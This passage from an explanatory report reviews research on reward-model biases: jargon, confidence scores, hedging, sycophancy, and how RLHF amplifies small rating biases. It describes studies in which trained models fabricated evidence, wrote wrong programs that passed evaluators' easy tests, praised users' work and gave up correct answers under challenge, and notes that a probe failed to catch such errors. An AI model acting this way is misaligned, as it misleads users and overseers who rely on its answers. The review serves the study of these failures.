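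The 54.4% figure may also be unreliable. GPT-4o labelled the answers for jargon after being told which answer in each pair had been chosen, and this may have influenced its labels. The paper describes the choices as human, but the Skywork collection includes synthetic datasets in which a model ranked the answers, so the natural sample is an uncertain record of what people like.

### How a weak correlation becomes a rule

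A reward model can learn a preference that raters don't have, even from accurate human votes. Suppose raters dislike jargon as much as the controlled pairs suggest, where they choose the answer with jargon 20.9% of the time, a penalty of 1.33 points on the Bradley-Terry scale. Suppose also that in natural pairs one answer is better in substance by three points, and the answer with jargon is the better one 64% of the time. Raters will choose the answer with jargon 84% of the time when it is better and about 1% of the time when it is worse, so it wins about 54% of the votes overall.

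A reward model that could assess an answer's substance would recover the penalty for jargon. If it can't, perhaps because that would require checking facts, it can only use vocabulary, and the best fit gives jargon a bonus of about 0.18 points instead.

A reward model that gives jargon a bonus of 0.18 predicts only a 54% chance that the answer with jargon will win. But when two answers differ in nothing else, the model will score the one with jargon higher every time, and raters would disagree with that ranking in about four cases out of five.

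The real reward models did not go that far on jargon. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models magnify small imbalances in their training data, but this explanation fits some of the other features badly. The longer answer won only 46% of the natural pairs that differed in length, and vague answers won only 4% of those that differed in vagueness. Yet the reward models preferred the longer version and the vague version in about 60% of controlled pairs, and magnifying the imbalance in the natural pairs can't explain why they would prefer vague answers.

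Something else must contribute. The rewrites may have changed more than the feature being tested. In the paper's example of vagueness, the vague answer is a bulleted list and the specific answer is prose. Answers with lists won 65.5% of the natural pairs that differed in structure, so the reward models may have been rewarding the bullets rather than the vagueness. Some of their preferences may also come from the language models they were built on.

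### Adding pairs in which jargon loses

To repair the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues added counterfactual training examples. For jargon, they found Skywork pairs in which neither answer had any and asked GPT-4o to add some to the rejected answer, keeping the chosen answer as the winner. They then trained each reward model further on 750 such pairs and 250 ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena.

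Average miscalibration across the five features fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Nearly all of the improvement came from vagueness, where miscalibration fell by about 23 percentage points, and jargon, where it fell by about 17. It fell by 3.4 points for length and rose slightly for structure and sycophancy, but those three changes could be due to chance. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, stayed about the same.

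For jargon, the repair reduced skew to about 22%, so the models chose the jargon version almost exactly as often as people did. But miscalibration remained above 33%, roughly what a model would get by choosing the jargon version at random in 22% of pairs. The repaired models had not become much better at identifying the questions where jargon was appropriate.

The design of the new examples may explain this. Jargon appears only in the answer that had already lost, so the reward model learns to associate jargon with worse answers, rather than to ignore it or to value it when a specialist asks a technical question. Adding jargon to some winning answers as well would weaken that association, but teaching the model what people prefer would also require human ratings of pairs in which jargon helps.

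Bharadwaj and colleagues acknowledge that RewardBench is a coarse measure of usefulness and that they covered only English questions with a single reply. They did not train a language model against the repaired reward models, so it is unclear how much less jargon such a model would write. Their pairs also keep the substance the same as far as possible, so they test for a preference for jargon and do not show whether jargon helps a wrong answer pass as right.

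### A high number after the answer

A confidence score is a more direct claim of competence than jargon. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models favour a high confidence score regardless of the answer. They took pairs of better and worse answers from RewardBench and added an instruction asking for confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. They appended a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each answer, drawing the number at random from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low.

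Leng and colleagues tested reward models on pairs of identical answers that differed only in their stated confidence scores, which makes the pairs unusually clean counterfactuals. The models consistently preferred the copy with high confidence, even when the answer was the worse one in its original pair. When the researchers gave the better answer a low score and the worse answer a high score, the models chose the worse answer much more often than they had without the scores. The main tests covered a conventional reward model and a model trained with DPO, which acts as its own reward model.

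Raters could hardly have taught the reward models directly to prefer high confidence scores, because preference datasets generally contain no such scores, as Leng and colleagues point out. The models must have generalized from another preference, possibly raters' dislike of hedges. Zhou and colleagues found a similar gap between raters and OpenAssistant's reward model, whose scores separated certain from hedged replies far more sharply than people's votes did. Leng and colleagues did not ask people to judge their pairs, though, and people might well prefer "Confidence: 9" to "Confidence: 1" too.

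Language models trained with RLHF or DPO also gave themselves high scores more often than they did before that training, when their scores were more widely spread.

Leng and colleagues proposed two repairs for training with PPO, a standard algorithm for adjusting a policy to a reward model. The first, PPO-M, trains the reward model further with this loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(R(y_c,h)-R(y_c,l)\big) - \log\sigma\big(R(y_r,l)-R(y_r,h)\big)$$

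Here y_c is the chosen answer, y_r is the rejected one, and h and l are high and low confidence scores. The loss trains the reward model to reward high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones.

The other repair, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence line, scores the bare answer, and compares that score with a running average of past scores:

$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

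In this formula, r̂ is the bare answer's score, r̄ is the running average, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If an answer scores one point above average, a confidence of 0.9 adds 0.8 points to its reward. If it scores one point below average, the same confidence subtracts 0.8 points.

The table gives results for Llama3-8B answering CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, without writing out its reasoning. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, after sorting the answers by confidence. The last column is the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, where guessing would give 0.5.

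| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Telling right from wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 71.8% | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| Ordinary PPO | 76.4% | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| PPO-M | 77.1% | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| PPO-C | 77.0% | 0.05 | 0.58 |

Both repairs reduced the error without reducing accuracy, but the model's confidence became no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. If the model was overconfident at every level, the figures imply that its average stated confidence fell from about 94% after ordinary PPO to 82% after PPO-C. The improvement on this test therefore seems to come from lowering the model's stated confidence in all its answers. Across Leng and colleagues' six tests, the measure of how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones stayed between 0.49 and 0.61 for the repaired Llama models when they answered directly.

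Ordinary PPO also reduced calibration error here, although Leng and colleagues say it worsens calibration. For Llama, the error fell in 9 of 12 comparisons. Stated confidence was already near its ceiling and stayed there while accuracy rose, which narrowed the gap between them.

A version of the repair for DPO had a larger effect. On a test of science questions with Mistral-7B, it raised the chance that a right answer got higher confidence than a wrong one from 0.58 to 0.72. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, it cut calibration error from 0.29 to 0.10. Extra training on the same answers without the confidence scores brought the error down to 0.21, so part of the gain came from the additional data.

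None of these methods needs a list of correct answers, which makes them easier to use but also limits them. Leng and colleagues treat the answer raters chose as the correct one. If raters chose a false answer because it sounded authoritative, PPO-M trains the reward model to favor high confidence for that answer. PPO-C has a further weakness. It compares each score with a running average, but a Bradley-Terry fit only compares answers to the same prompt, so an above-average score may only mean that the prompt is of a kind that tends to get high scores.

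### Reward models in 2026

Most of the reward models in these experiments date from 2024, but *One Bias After Another* (2026) still finds biases in state-of-the-art reward models and reduces only some of those biases. One is a preference for the writing style of particular model families. A developer who trains a policy with a reward model built on the same base model may therefore see high scores for familiar phrasing, regardless of the quality of the answers.

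*BiasReducer* (2026) lists confidence and hedging as possible biases, alongside length, verbosity and formatting. One of its benchmarks, RM-Bench-Hard, uses pairs in which the better answer has the plainer style, so a reward model that relies on style will get them wrong. The benchmark tests whether style can outweigh quality, but it doesn't isolate expressed confidence, as Leng and colleagues do by using identical answers. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) covers five style biases, including length and the number of paragraphs. Measuring these features separately matters because they are linked. Lamparth and colleagues identify sycophancy and expressed confidence as the features most likely to be affected when developers correct a reward model for length.

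### Which faults come from the raters

The best way to tell whether a bias comes from raters or the reward model is to have people judge pairs of answers that differ only in the feature being tested. If people favour the feature, the reward model has learned a real human preference. Structure is the clearest case, since people and reward models chose the more structured version equally often. Hosking and colleagues found that raters also miss errors in answers that sound authoritative, and a reward model that imitated those raters perfectly would have the same fault.

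Crowdworkers disliked jargon, but it had little effect on the reward model's scores. Most of the apparent preference for vagueness probably also comes from the reward model, although the human judges in that comparison were three experts whose standards ordinary raters may not share. The evidence on length is less clear. People rejected padding in these pairs, but with little agreement, and in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, longer explanations raised people's trust.

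Raters and reward models both seem to contribute to the bias toward confident answers. Raters mark hedged answers down somewhat. Reward models widen this into a large gap between hedged and certain replies, and apply the same preference to numerical confidence scores, which raters had hardly ever seen.

Developers can correct a reward model's indifference to jargon by asking the same sort of raters to compare better-chosen pairs of answers. But more of these ratings would only confirm the raters' own trust in false answers that sound authoritative. Raters will keep preferring such answers until someone checks the facts for them.

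## What training does with a small bias in the ratings

In the preference data that Zhou and colleagues examined, a text with a hedge won about 47% of the time, so raters only mildly disliked hedging. Training can still turn a slight bias like this into a strong habit, because it keeps moving probability towards whatever scores higher, even after the model's habits match the raters' tastes.

### Why a feature spreads

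The ideal solution for RLHF multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(kr), where r is the answer's reward and k = 1/β is the optimisation strength.

Shapira and colleagues use this weight to calculate what happens to any behaviour that one can measure. Let g be the measurement, such as the number of exact figures in an answer, or 1 for a confident answer and 0 for any other. After training, the average of g is a weighted average over the starting model's answers. Subtracting the original average gives the change:

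$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{trained}}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{start}}[g]=\frac{\mathbb{E}[g\,e^{kr}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{kr}]}-\mathbb{E}[g]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(g,\,e^{kr})}{\mathbb{E}[e^{kr}]}$$

The unlabelled averages are over the starting model's answers to one prompt. The denominator is always positive, so the behaviour becomes more common exactly when g and the weight tend to rise together. Shapira and colleagues prove this for any bounded measure of behaviour and then apply it to agreement with a user's false belief. A feature can spread even if the reward model doesn't reward it directly. For example, jargon would spread if the reward model rewarded only length and the answers with jargon were longer.

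For a feature that an answer either has or lacks, training multiplies the odds of the feature by m₁/m₀, where m₁ is the average weight of answers with the feature and m₀ is the average weight of answers without it.

### A 55% preference in numbers

Suppose raters choose a confident answer over a plain one 55% of the time when the two have the same substance. By the Bradley-Terry formula, this gives confident wording a bonus of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20 points. Suppose also that the starting model words 30% of its answers confidently and that the optimisation strength is 10 (β = 0.1).

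Training then multiplies the odds of a confident answer over a plain one by exp(10 × 0.20), or about 7.4. The odds rise from 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, to about 3.2, so the share of confident answers rises from 30% to about 76%. The table repeats the calculation for other starting shares and strengths.

| Share before training | Strength 1 | Strength 5 | Strength 10 | Strength 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
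| 1% | 1.2% | 2.7% | 7% | 36% |
| 30% | 34% | 54% | 76% | 96% |
| 50% | 55% | 73% | 88% | 98% |

At strength 1, a model that starts with an even split ends up at 55%, the same as the raters. At any greater strength, it ends up above 55%.

The 76% depends on the reward model having learned the raters' preference exactly and giving every confident answer the same bonus. It also depends on confident answers scoring no better or worse than plain ones apart from that bonus, and on nothing else in the reward penalising confidence. Finally, training has to reach the ideal solution, which real training only approximates.

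That last assumption is the weakest, because answers differ in many ways besides confidence. If their other qualities spread the scores along a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, the ideal solution at strength 10 would raise the average score by about ten points. The starting model would practically never write an answer that good, so training would have almost none to reinforce. If the average rose by a more plausible 2.5 points, the effective strength would be about 2.5, and the share of confident answers would reach only 41%. A 55% preference can therefore come close to its full effect only where the answers' other qualities make little difference to the reward model's scores.

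Confident wording would also become a poorer guide to accuracy. Suppose a model always gets half of a set of questions right and the other half wrong, and it words 30% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones confidently. A confident answer is then right 75% of the time. Training at strength 10 raises those shares to 76% and 45%, so a confident answer is right only 63% of the time, even though the model's overall accuracy hasn't changed.

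### Features that the starting model rarely shows

The same bonus and strength that raise a cue's frequency from 30% to 76% would raise one that starts at 1% to only 7%. If the starting model never shows the cue, no weight can make it appear.

Shapira and colleagues note that knowledge can protect a model from learning to agree with users' mistakes. If its confidence in a fact is high enough that it corrects the user nearly every time, it produces almost no agreeing answers for training to reinforce. But this protection can weaken if developers train the finished model again. With the same reward and strength, the weights from the two rounds multiply, so the result matches a single round at strength 20, which raises the share of answers containing a cue from 1% to 36%.

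### Best-of-N

Under best-of-N, only an answer's rank matters. Let U be the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. That answer wins if the other N − 1 draws all score lower, which happens with probability U^(N−1), leaving ties aside. Shapira and colleagues show that the behaviour then changes by

$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(g,\;U^{N-1}\big)$$

In best-of-N sampling with N = 16, an answer that outscores 99% of possible answers is about 14 times as likely to be returned as in a single ordinary draw, while a median answer is about 1/2,000 as likely.

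If confidence were the only difference between answers, best-of-4 would return a confident answer unless all four were plain. If 30% of the answers sampled from are confident, the chance of that is again 76%, even if raters prefer confidence by only 50.1% to 49.9%. When other qualities vary along the bell curve described above, a bonus of 0.20 points seldom decides which answer wins. The confident share rises from 30% to about 38% with N at 16 and 41% with N at 100.

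### When the average preference misleads

When training is weak, exp(kr) is close to 1 + kr, so a feature spreads if answers that have it earn a higher reward on average. Shapira and colleagues take all pairs in which only one answer has the feature and average the log-odds that raters prefer that answer. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula, answers with the feature earn a higher average reward exactly when the average log-odds are positive.

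A feature can win most votes and still fail this test, because log-odds heavily weight rare, lopsided losses. Suppose raters choose the confident answer 55% of the time in 95 of 100 pairs. In the other five, the confident answer claims something absurd, and raters choose it only 1% of the time. The confident answer wins 52% of votes overall, but its average log-odds are −0.04, so very weak training would make confident wording slightly rarer.

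Stronger training reverses this. At strength 10, the absurd answers, which raters penalize, have almost no weight left, while each of the other confident answers has 7.4 times the weight of a plain one. The overall share of confident answers rises from 30% to 75%.

The reversal can also go the other way, as Shapira and colleagues show with a made-up reward. Suppose, for example, that half the answers are confident and score 1. The plain answers score 0, except for the one in a hundred that is excellent and scores 3. Training at strength 1 raises the confident share to 70%, but at strength 3 the excellent plain answers dominate and the confident share falls to 20%. So a small trial run doesn't always predict the result of hard training.

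A bias in the ratings is also less certain to carry over to the reward when the reward model fits people's choices badly. Shapira and colleagues prove that the bias still carries over if it is large compared with the reward model's average error. If all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, a 55% preference meets their condition only when the model's predictions are off by less than 1.8 percentage points on average. That is a demanding standard, given that the reward models in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment hardly tracked people's choices about jargon. With a larger error, the bias may still carry over, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

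### Testing the prediction on agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers that supported the user and 64 that put accuracy first. They scored all 128 with public reward models trained on human comparisons.

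On roughly 30–40% of prompts, answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average than answers that corrected the user, while on the rest the corrections scored higher. The share was similar for three reward models with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

The researchers then applied best-of-N to answers from a different model. A larger N produced more agreement with users on prompts where the reward model had scored agreement above correction, and less on prompts where it had scored correction higher. The same reward model both sorted the prompts and selected the answers, which weakens this evidence. The test mainly shows that a bias measured on one model's answers carries over to another's. The second model also agreed with users more often after PPO training than before it, but this was a single comparison.

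Some of the tilt may come from tone. The two sets of answers came from different instructions, and the instruction to support the user may also have made answers sound more assertive or encouraging. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this and did not control for length or sentiment. Their 30–40% figure could therefore partly reflect a reward for confident wording, in addition to any reward for agreement.

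### The agreement penalty

Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction. They look for a policy that endorses false beliefs no more often than the starting model did, and otherwise stays as close as possible, in KL divergence, to what ordinary training would produce. There is only one such policy. Developers would get it by subtracting a fixed amount from the reward of every answer that endorses the user's false belief:

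$$\lambda=\max\Big\{0,\;\frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\Big\}$$

Here m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers. In the example with the 55% preference, with agreement as the feature, the penalty is (1/10) × ln 7.4, or 0.20 points. This cancels the bonus exactly, so the share of agreeing answers stays at its starting value of 30%.

A separate penalty for each prompt would take a lot of computation and might not work on new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also describe a single penalty that keeps agreement steady on average. They tested neither version, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

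The penalty is hard to apply because developers need a way to detect agreement and must know which of the users' beliefs are false. The detector must recognise even agreement conveyed through selective framing, and training may produce answers that it misses. Confident wording would pose the same problem. A penalty on all confident answers would also suppress the justified ones. Penalising only the wrong ones would require knowing which answers are wrong, and developers who knew that could simply reward correctness.

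### Training models to satisfy hurried judges

These calculations start from a bias that someone has already measured. Wen and colleagues trained models on rewards that developers might plausibly use and had people judge the models' answers before and after training.

One task was to choose between the correct answer to a question about a long passage and the most tempting wrong answer, and then to argue for the choice. The other was to write a Python program that solved a benchmark problem. The benchmark had an average of 34 tests per problem. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an argument and ten to judge a program. In both tasks, the researchers could compare the evaluators' verdicts with the truth.

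They used three rewards:

- A task-specific reward model for the questions, trained on people's verdicts about answers and arguments from earlier research, in which evaluators had no time limit.
- A general reward model for the questions, trained on about 39,000 votes from Chatbot Arena.
- For programs, a simple rule that gave a reward if the program passed the two easiest tests. It imitated the simple tests that evaluators had written in the pilot.

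The language models, Llama-2-7B for questions and DeepSeek-Coder-7B for programs, first learned from good examples and then trained with PPO.

Wen and colleagues hired 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge answers to the questions. They had started with 45 and dropped those who did badly in a trial, particularly people who simply agreed with the model. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, out of an original 20, judged the programs. No evaluator knew which version of a model had written an answer or saw the same question twice. Evaluators said how sure they were that an answer was correct, and anything above 50% counted as approval. They earned $3 for a correct verdict on a question and $1.50 for an incorrect one.

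| Reward used in training | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, roughly 100 in each setting, so a change in which questions the model failed can't explain the rise.

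Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. If it had not changed at all, wrong answers would account for about 8.4 of the 9.4 points of extra approval with the general reward model, and for all 14.3 points with programs. With the task-specific reward model, approval of wrong answers would have risen by about 11 points and approval of right ones would have fallen by about 5. Evaluators in that setting ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on two-option questions, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

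Error rates rose for most evaluators in all three settings (71%, 76% and 90%, in the order of the table), so a few gullible evaluators could not have produced these results alone. Evaluators also put in at least as much effort after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes for questions in both conditions, spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

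Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward and had people judge answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness went up, approval rose slightly or fell, and false positives increased much less than with the flawed rewards. This suggests that those rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the damage. On the questions, the new reward did not depend on how well the models argued, and their unconvincing explanations often left evaluators unsure.

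### What the trained models had learned

Wen and colleagues used evaluators' explanations of their verdicts to work out why the trained models were harder to judge. Only some of the changes after training involved credibility cues.

| What the trained models did | What kind of change it was |
|---|---|
| Supported wrong answers with more convincing fabricated evidence | False content, often presented with quotation marks or exact figures |
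| Quoted passages selectively | Real content that misleads |
| Argued for one option throughout | More coherent presentation |
| Made causal errors that were harder to spot | Flawed reasoning that looks sound |
| Wrote wrong programs that passed evaluators' tests | Partial success on the task |
| Wrote programs with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic | Harder checking |
| Avoided code that would obviously crash on unusual inputs | Fewer visible mistakes |

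The fabricated evidence most resembles the cues that raters respond to elsewhere. In one argument, the trained model claimed that open-access journals would bring publishers more money, and quoted estimates that open access would add billions of dollars a year to the British and American economies. Wen and colleagues classify these statistics as fabricated. Even if true, they would describe national economies, not publishers' funds. The evaluator agreed with the argument and gave the statistics as a reason.

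The models fabricated evidence before RLHF too, but evaluators often found it nonsensical or irrelevant. This fits the theory above, since training can only reinforce what a model already sometimes does. It also means the higher false positive rate does not measure the effect of exact figures or quotation marks by themselves. The researchers did not vary these cues while keeping the argument the same, and they did not report whether the trained models sounded more confident.

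The programming results have even less to do with credibility cues. Training rewarded the models for passing two easy tests, and they learned to pass easy tests in general, including new ones that evaluators wrote later. In one case, evaluators found the error in the untrained model's program by reading it, because its structure was clear. They could not follow the trained model's program, so they wrote three tests, all of which it passed. It passed only 33% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58% for the untrained model's program. The trained model's tangled code hardly looked trustworthy, but it led evaluators to rely on the kind of test that the model had learned to pass.

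Wen and colleagues also tried to catch the errors automatically with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than guessing on these models.

### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code for these experiments and found serious problems with the question-answering task. The reward models received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the passage, so they had no direct way to determine whether an answer was correct.

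The language model also received little of each passage, because the code cut it to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, and it judged that 86–88% of the shortened ones lacked enough information to settle the question. When they reran the original training, the resulting models each gave one letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

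They then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, giving the full passage to both the language model and the reward model. They also switched to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment.

To find out which change mattered, Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model and the new prompts but cut the passages again. Accuracy stayed near chance, so access to the passage explains most of the improvement. They define reward hacking as accuracy falling while the reward rises. That did not happen, and they conclude that the original result is fragile. Their definition is narrower than Wen and colleagues' concern because it excludes a model whose accuracy stays flat while its arguments become more persuasive, even though such a model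 could mislead people more often. Only human evaluators could detect that, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study.

Wen and colleagues told Chandna and colleagues that the limited information was intentional, meant to imitate people who can't read everything, but Wen and colleagues' paper doesn't mention this. Wen and colleagues also pointed to earlier research in which judges couldn't see the whole passage. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations.

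Given this criticism, the experiment is poor evidence that ordinary RLHF fails to make models more accurate, since neither the language model nor the reward model had what it needed to learn accuracy. It is still reasonable evidence of what happens when the model usually cannot find the correct answer and the reward model cannot check the facts. The model could usually answer correctly only by guessing, so a convincing argument was easier to produce. Once it could read the passage, answering correctly became a practical way to earn reward.

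That situation is extreme, but it sometimes occurs outside the laboratory. Users ask models about topics the models know little about, and raters compare answers without opening the sources. The experiment is more informative about those prompts than about prompts where a model can find the answer and a rater can recognise it.

The result for programs is more reliable because the reward came from running the code and so depended partly on correctness, but Chandna and colleagues found flaws there too. The training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model, so it is unknown how much of the increase in false positives would remain without these limits.

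### Small models and short time limits

Both language models had about seven billion parameters and are now several generations old. A current model would answer most of these questions correctly and write better programs, leaving fewer errors for people to miss. But each remaining error might be harder to spot, because a stronger model can also argue for it more convincingly. We can't tell from these experiments which effect would be larger.

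The time limits made judging harder. A 5,000-token passage is roughly 3,700 words and takes about 15 minutes to read at a normal pace, so evaluators could read a fifth of it in the three minutes they had. Their error rates were above 40% even before RLHF. Longer limits would probably have lowered both false positive rates, but perhaps not equally. Evaluators with time to look up an invented quotation would notice that it was fake, but they might miss a subtle error in reasoning even after a careful reading.

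Wen and colleagues followed earlier studies in setting these limits. Some real raters take even less time. Wen and colleagues note that crowdsourced feedback often comes from anonymous, untrained people who may spend only a minute on it. This describes voters on a public site fairly well, but it is less true of experts whom a laboratory pays to check answers. The study also asked raters only whether an answer was correct. The researchers suggest that raters might be harder to fool if they gave more detailed feedback, such as marking individual errors, but they did not test this.

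### Llama 4 on LMArena

Meta may have tuned a model to please voters on LMArena in April 2025. It released its Llama 4 models that month and advertised a high LMArena score for one of them, Maverick, but the version that earned the score was not the one people could download. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena then changed its rules for entries, added the released version and published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results.

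Meta had disclosed part of this. Its launch announcement, which Willison also reproduces, attributed the score of 1417 to "an experimental chat version". Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* gives the entry's label as Maverick "optimized for conversationalty" [sic]. All Global News' *Meta's Maverick AI Model Performance* repeats a company spokesperson's statement to TechCrunch that the entry was "a chat optimized version we experimented with". The released model did much worse, placing 32nd according to a post that appears in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

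These statements show that Meta entered a version tuned for conversation, and LMArena's wording suggests that Meta tuned it to people's preferences. They don't show how Meta did this, or whether Meta used votes from the site for training. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* suggests that detailed, well-structured answers may have appealed to evaluators. The experimental version might also have been better at conversation, which would have given voters good reason to prefer it. The difference in rank shows how much a change of version can affect votes, but one would have to compare the accuracy of both versions on the same questions to find out whether voters were rewarding style over substance.

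## Agreement with the rater as a source of high ratings

A model can tailor its answer to a user's opinion because users often reveal what they think in the question. Someone who asks "Mercury is the hottest planet, isn't it?" shows which answer will please them, and the model can agree without knowing any astronomy.

### Why agreement looks like knowledge

People who think a claim is true tend to see someone who repeats it as competent. They may also see that person as well disposed towards them, since friends and allies often side with each other.

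Inferring competence from agreement is reasonable if the speaker reached the opinion independently. Suppose a user is 80% sure that the hottest planet is Mercury and thinks the only alternative is Venus. The user also thinks the model is equally likely to be an expert, who names the right planet 95% of the time, or a guesser, who is right half the time. If the model says Mercury, the user should raise the probability that it is an expert from 50% to 61%. If it says Venus, the user should lower that probability from 50% to 32%. Venus is the correct answer, so even a user who reasons correctly from a mistaken belief will find the model less credible for giving it.

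The calculation fails if the model has copied the user. A model that repeats the user's belief will say Mercury whether or not it knows anything about planets, so its agreement is not evidence that the answer is correct. A user who states their opinion in the question makes this copying possible, and may not account for it when judging the answer.

The effect of agreement on ratings also depends on whose opinion the model agrees with. A ChatGPT user who presses the thumbs-up button is rating an answer to their own question. Paid annotators often rate answers to other people's questions, so they have less reason to like an answer that confirms the asker's mistake.

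### Agreeing, praising and giving way

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for several kinds of sycophancy. When a user suggested a wrong answer and added "but I'm really not sure", accuracy fell by as much as 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2. When users attributed famous poems to the wrong poets, the assistants often discussed the poem without correcting the name, although they could identify the real poet when asked.

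A model can also agree with a user who has made no factual claim, by praising work the user likes. Sharma and colleagues asked assistants to comment on arguments, poems and mathematical solutions, and varied whether the user claimed to like the text or to have written it. The assistants were more positive about work the user liked and more negative about work the user disliked. Claude 2 called an argument about the sun's colour "a strong scientific argument" for a user who liked it, but told a user who disliked it that the same argument "rests on a flawed premise".

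A model can also abandon a correct answer when challenged. Sharma and colleagues responded to each answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" GPT-4 then changed its answer 32% of the time and Claude 1.3 86%. The challenge sometimes helped on one set of reasoning problems, but overall the assistants abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones. GPT-4's stated confidence averaged 98.9% both before and after the challenge, even though it had changed about a third of its answers.

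Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions, so its apologies gave users almost no information about whether the first answer was wrong. A user who already thought that answer was wrong would probably find the apology honest.

### What the preference data reward

Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset to find out whether human ratings encourage this behaviour. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and an authoritative tone. A logistic regression on these features correctly predicted which answer the rater had chosen in 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same dataset.

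Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, though authoritativeness was a better predictor in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred. No single feature changed that likelihood by more than about six percentage points, so agreement with the user could raise it from 50% to about 56% at most if nothing else differed.

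The feature is too broad to measure sycophancy by itself. If a user mentions being vegetarian and asks for a recipe, a vegetarian recipe matches the user's preferences better than a beef stew, and raters are right to prefer it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by separating appropriate from inappropriate agreement. A language model first judged whether the user's claim was valid, then scored how strongly each answer supported it.

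They applied the grader to HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by annotators in five countries. The "gap" in the table is the share of pairs in which raters chose the more agreeable answer minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one. The second row, calculated from the published shares, leaves out pairs in which the two answers were equally agreeable.

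| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, all claims | +10.6 points | +8.6 points | +1.5 points |
| More agreeable answer's win rate, without ties | 59% | 59% | 52% |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 points | +14.2 points | +4.1 points |
| Gap, contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 points | +19.6 points | +3.3 points |
| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 points | +23.4 points | −2.3 points |

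Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple view that annotators teach models to flatter. Much of the preference for agreement occurs where the user is right, and ties are the most common outcome in all three datasets. This conclusion fits Community Alignment well but Chatbot Arena less well. On Chatbot Arena, where people usually rate answers to their own prompts, the preference for agreement was stronger for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones. It also grew from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 points for high-stakes ones, whereas in HH-RLHF it shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 points.

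These differences may come from the raters' roles. The crowdworkers who produced HH-RLHF had to choose the more helpful answer as though they had written the requests. Community Alignment's annotators took part in a study about diverse values, which may have encouraged a more detached judgement. But the datasets also contain different questions and answers, which could also explain the differences. On Chatbot Arena, the two answers usually come from different models, and a better model might also be more agreeable.

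Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even justified agreement can cause problems later, because a reward model trained on many valid claims may learn to reward agreement in general, much as it can learn to reward jargon.

### When the falsehood is well argued

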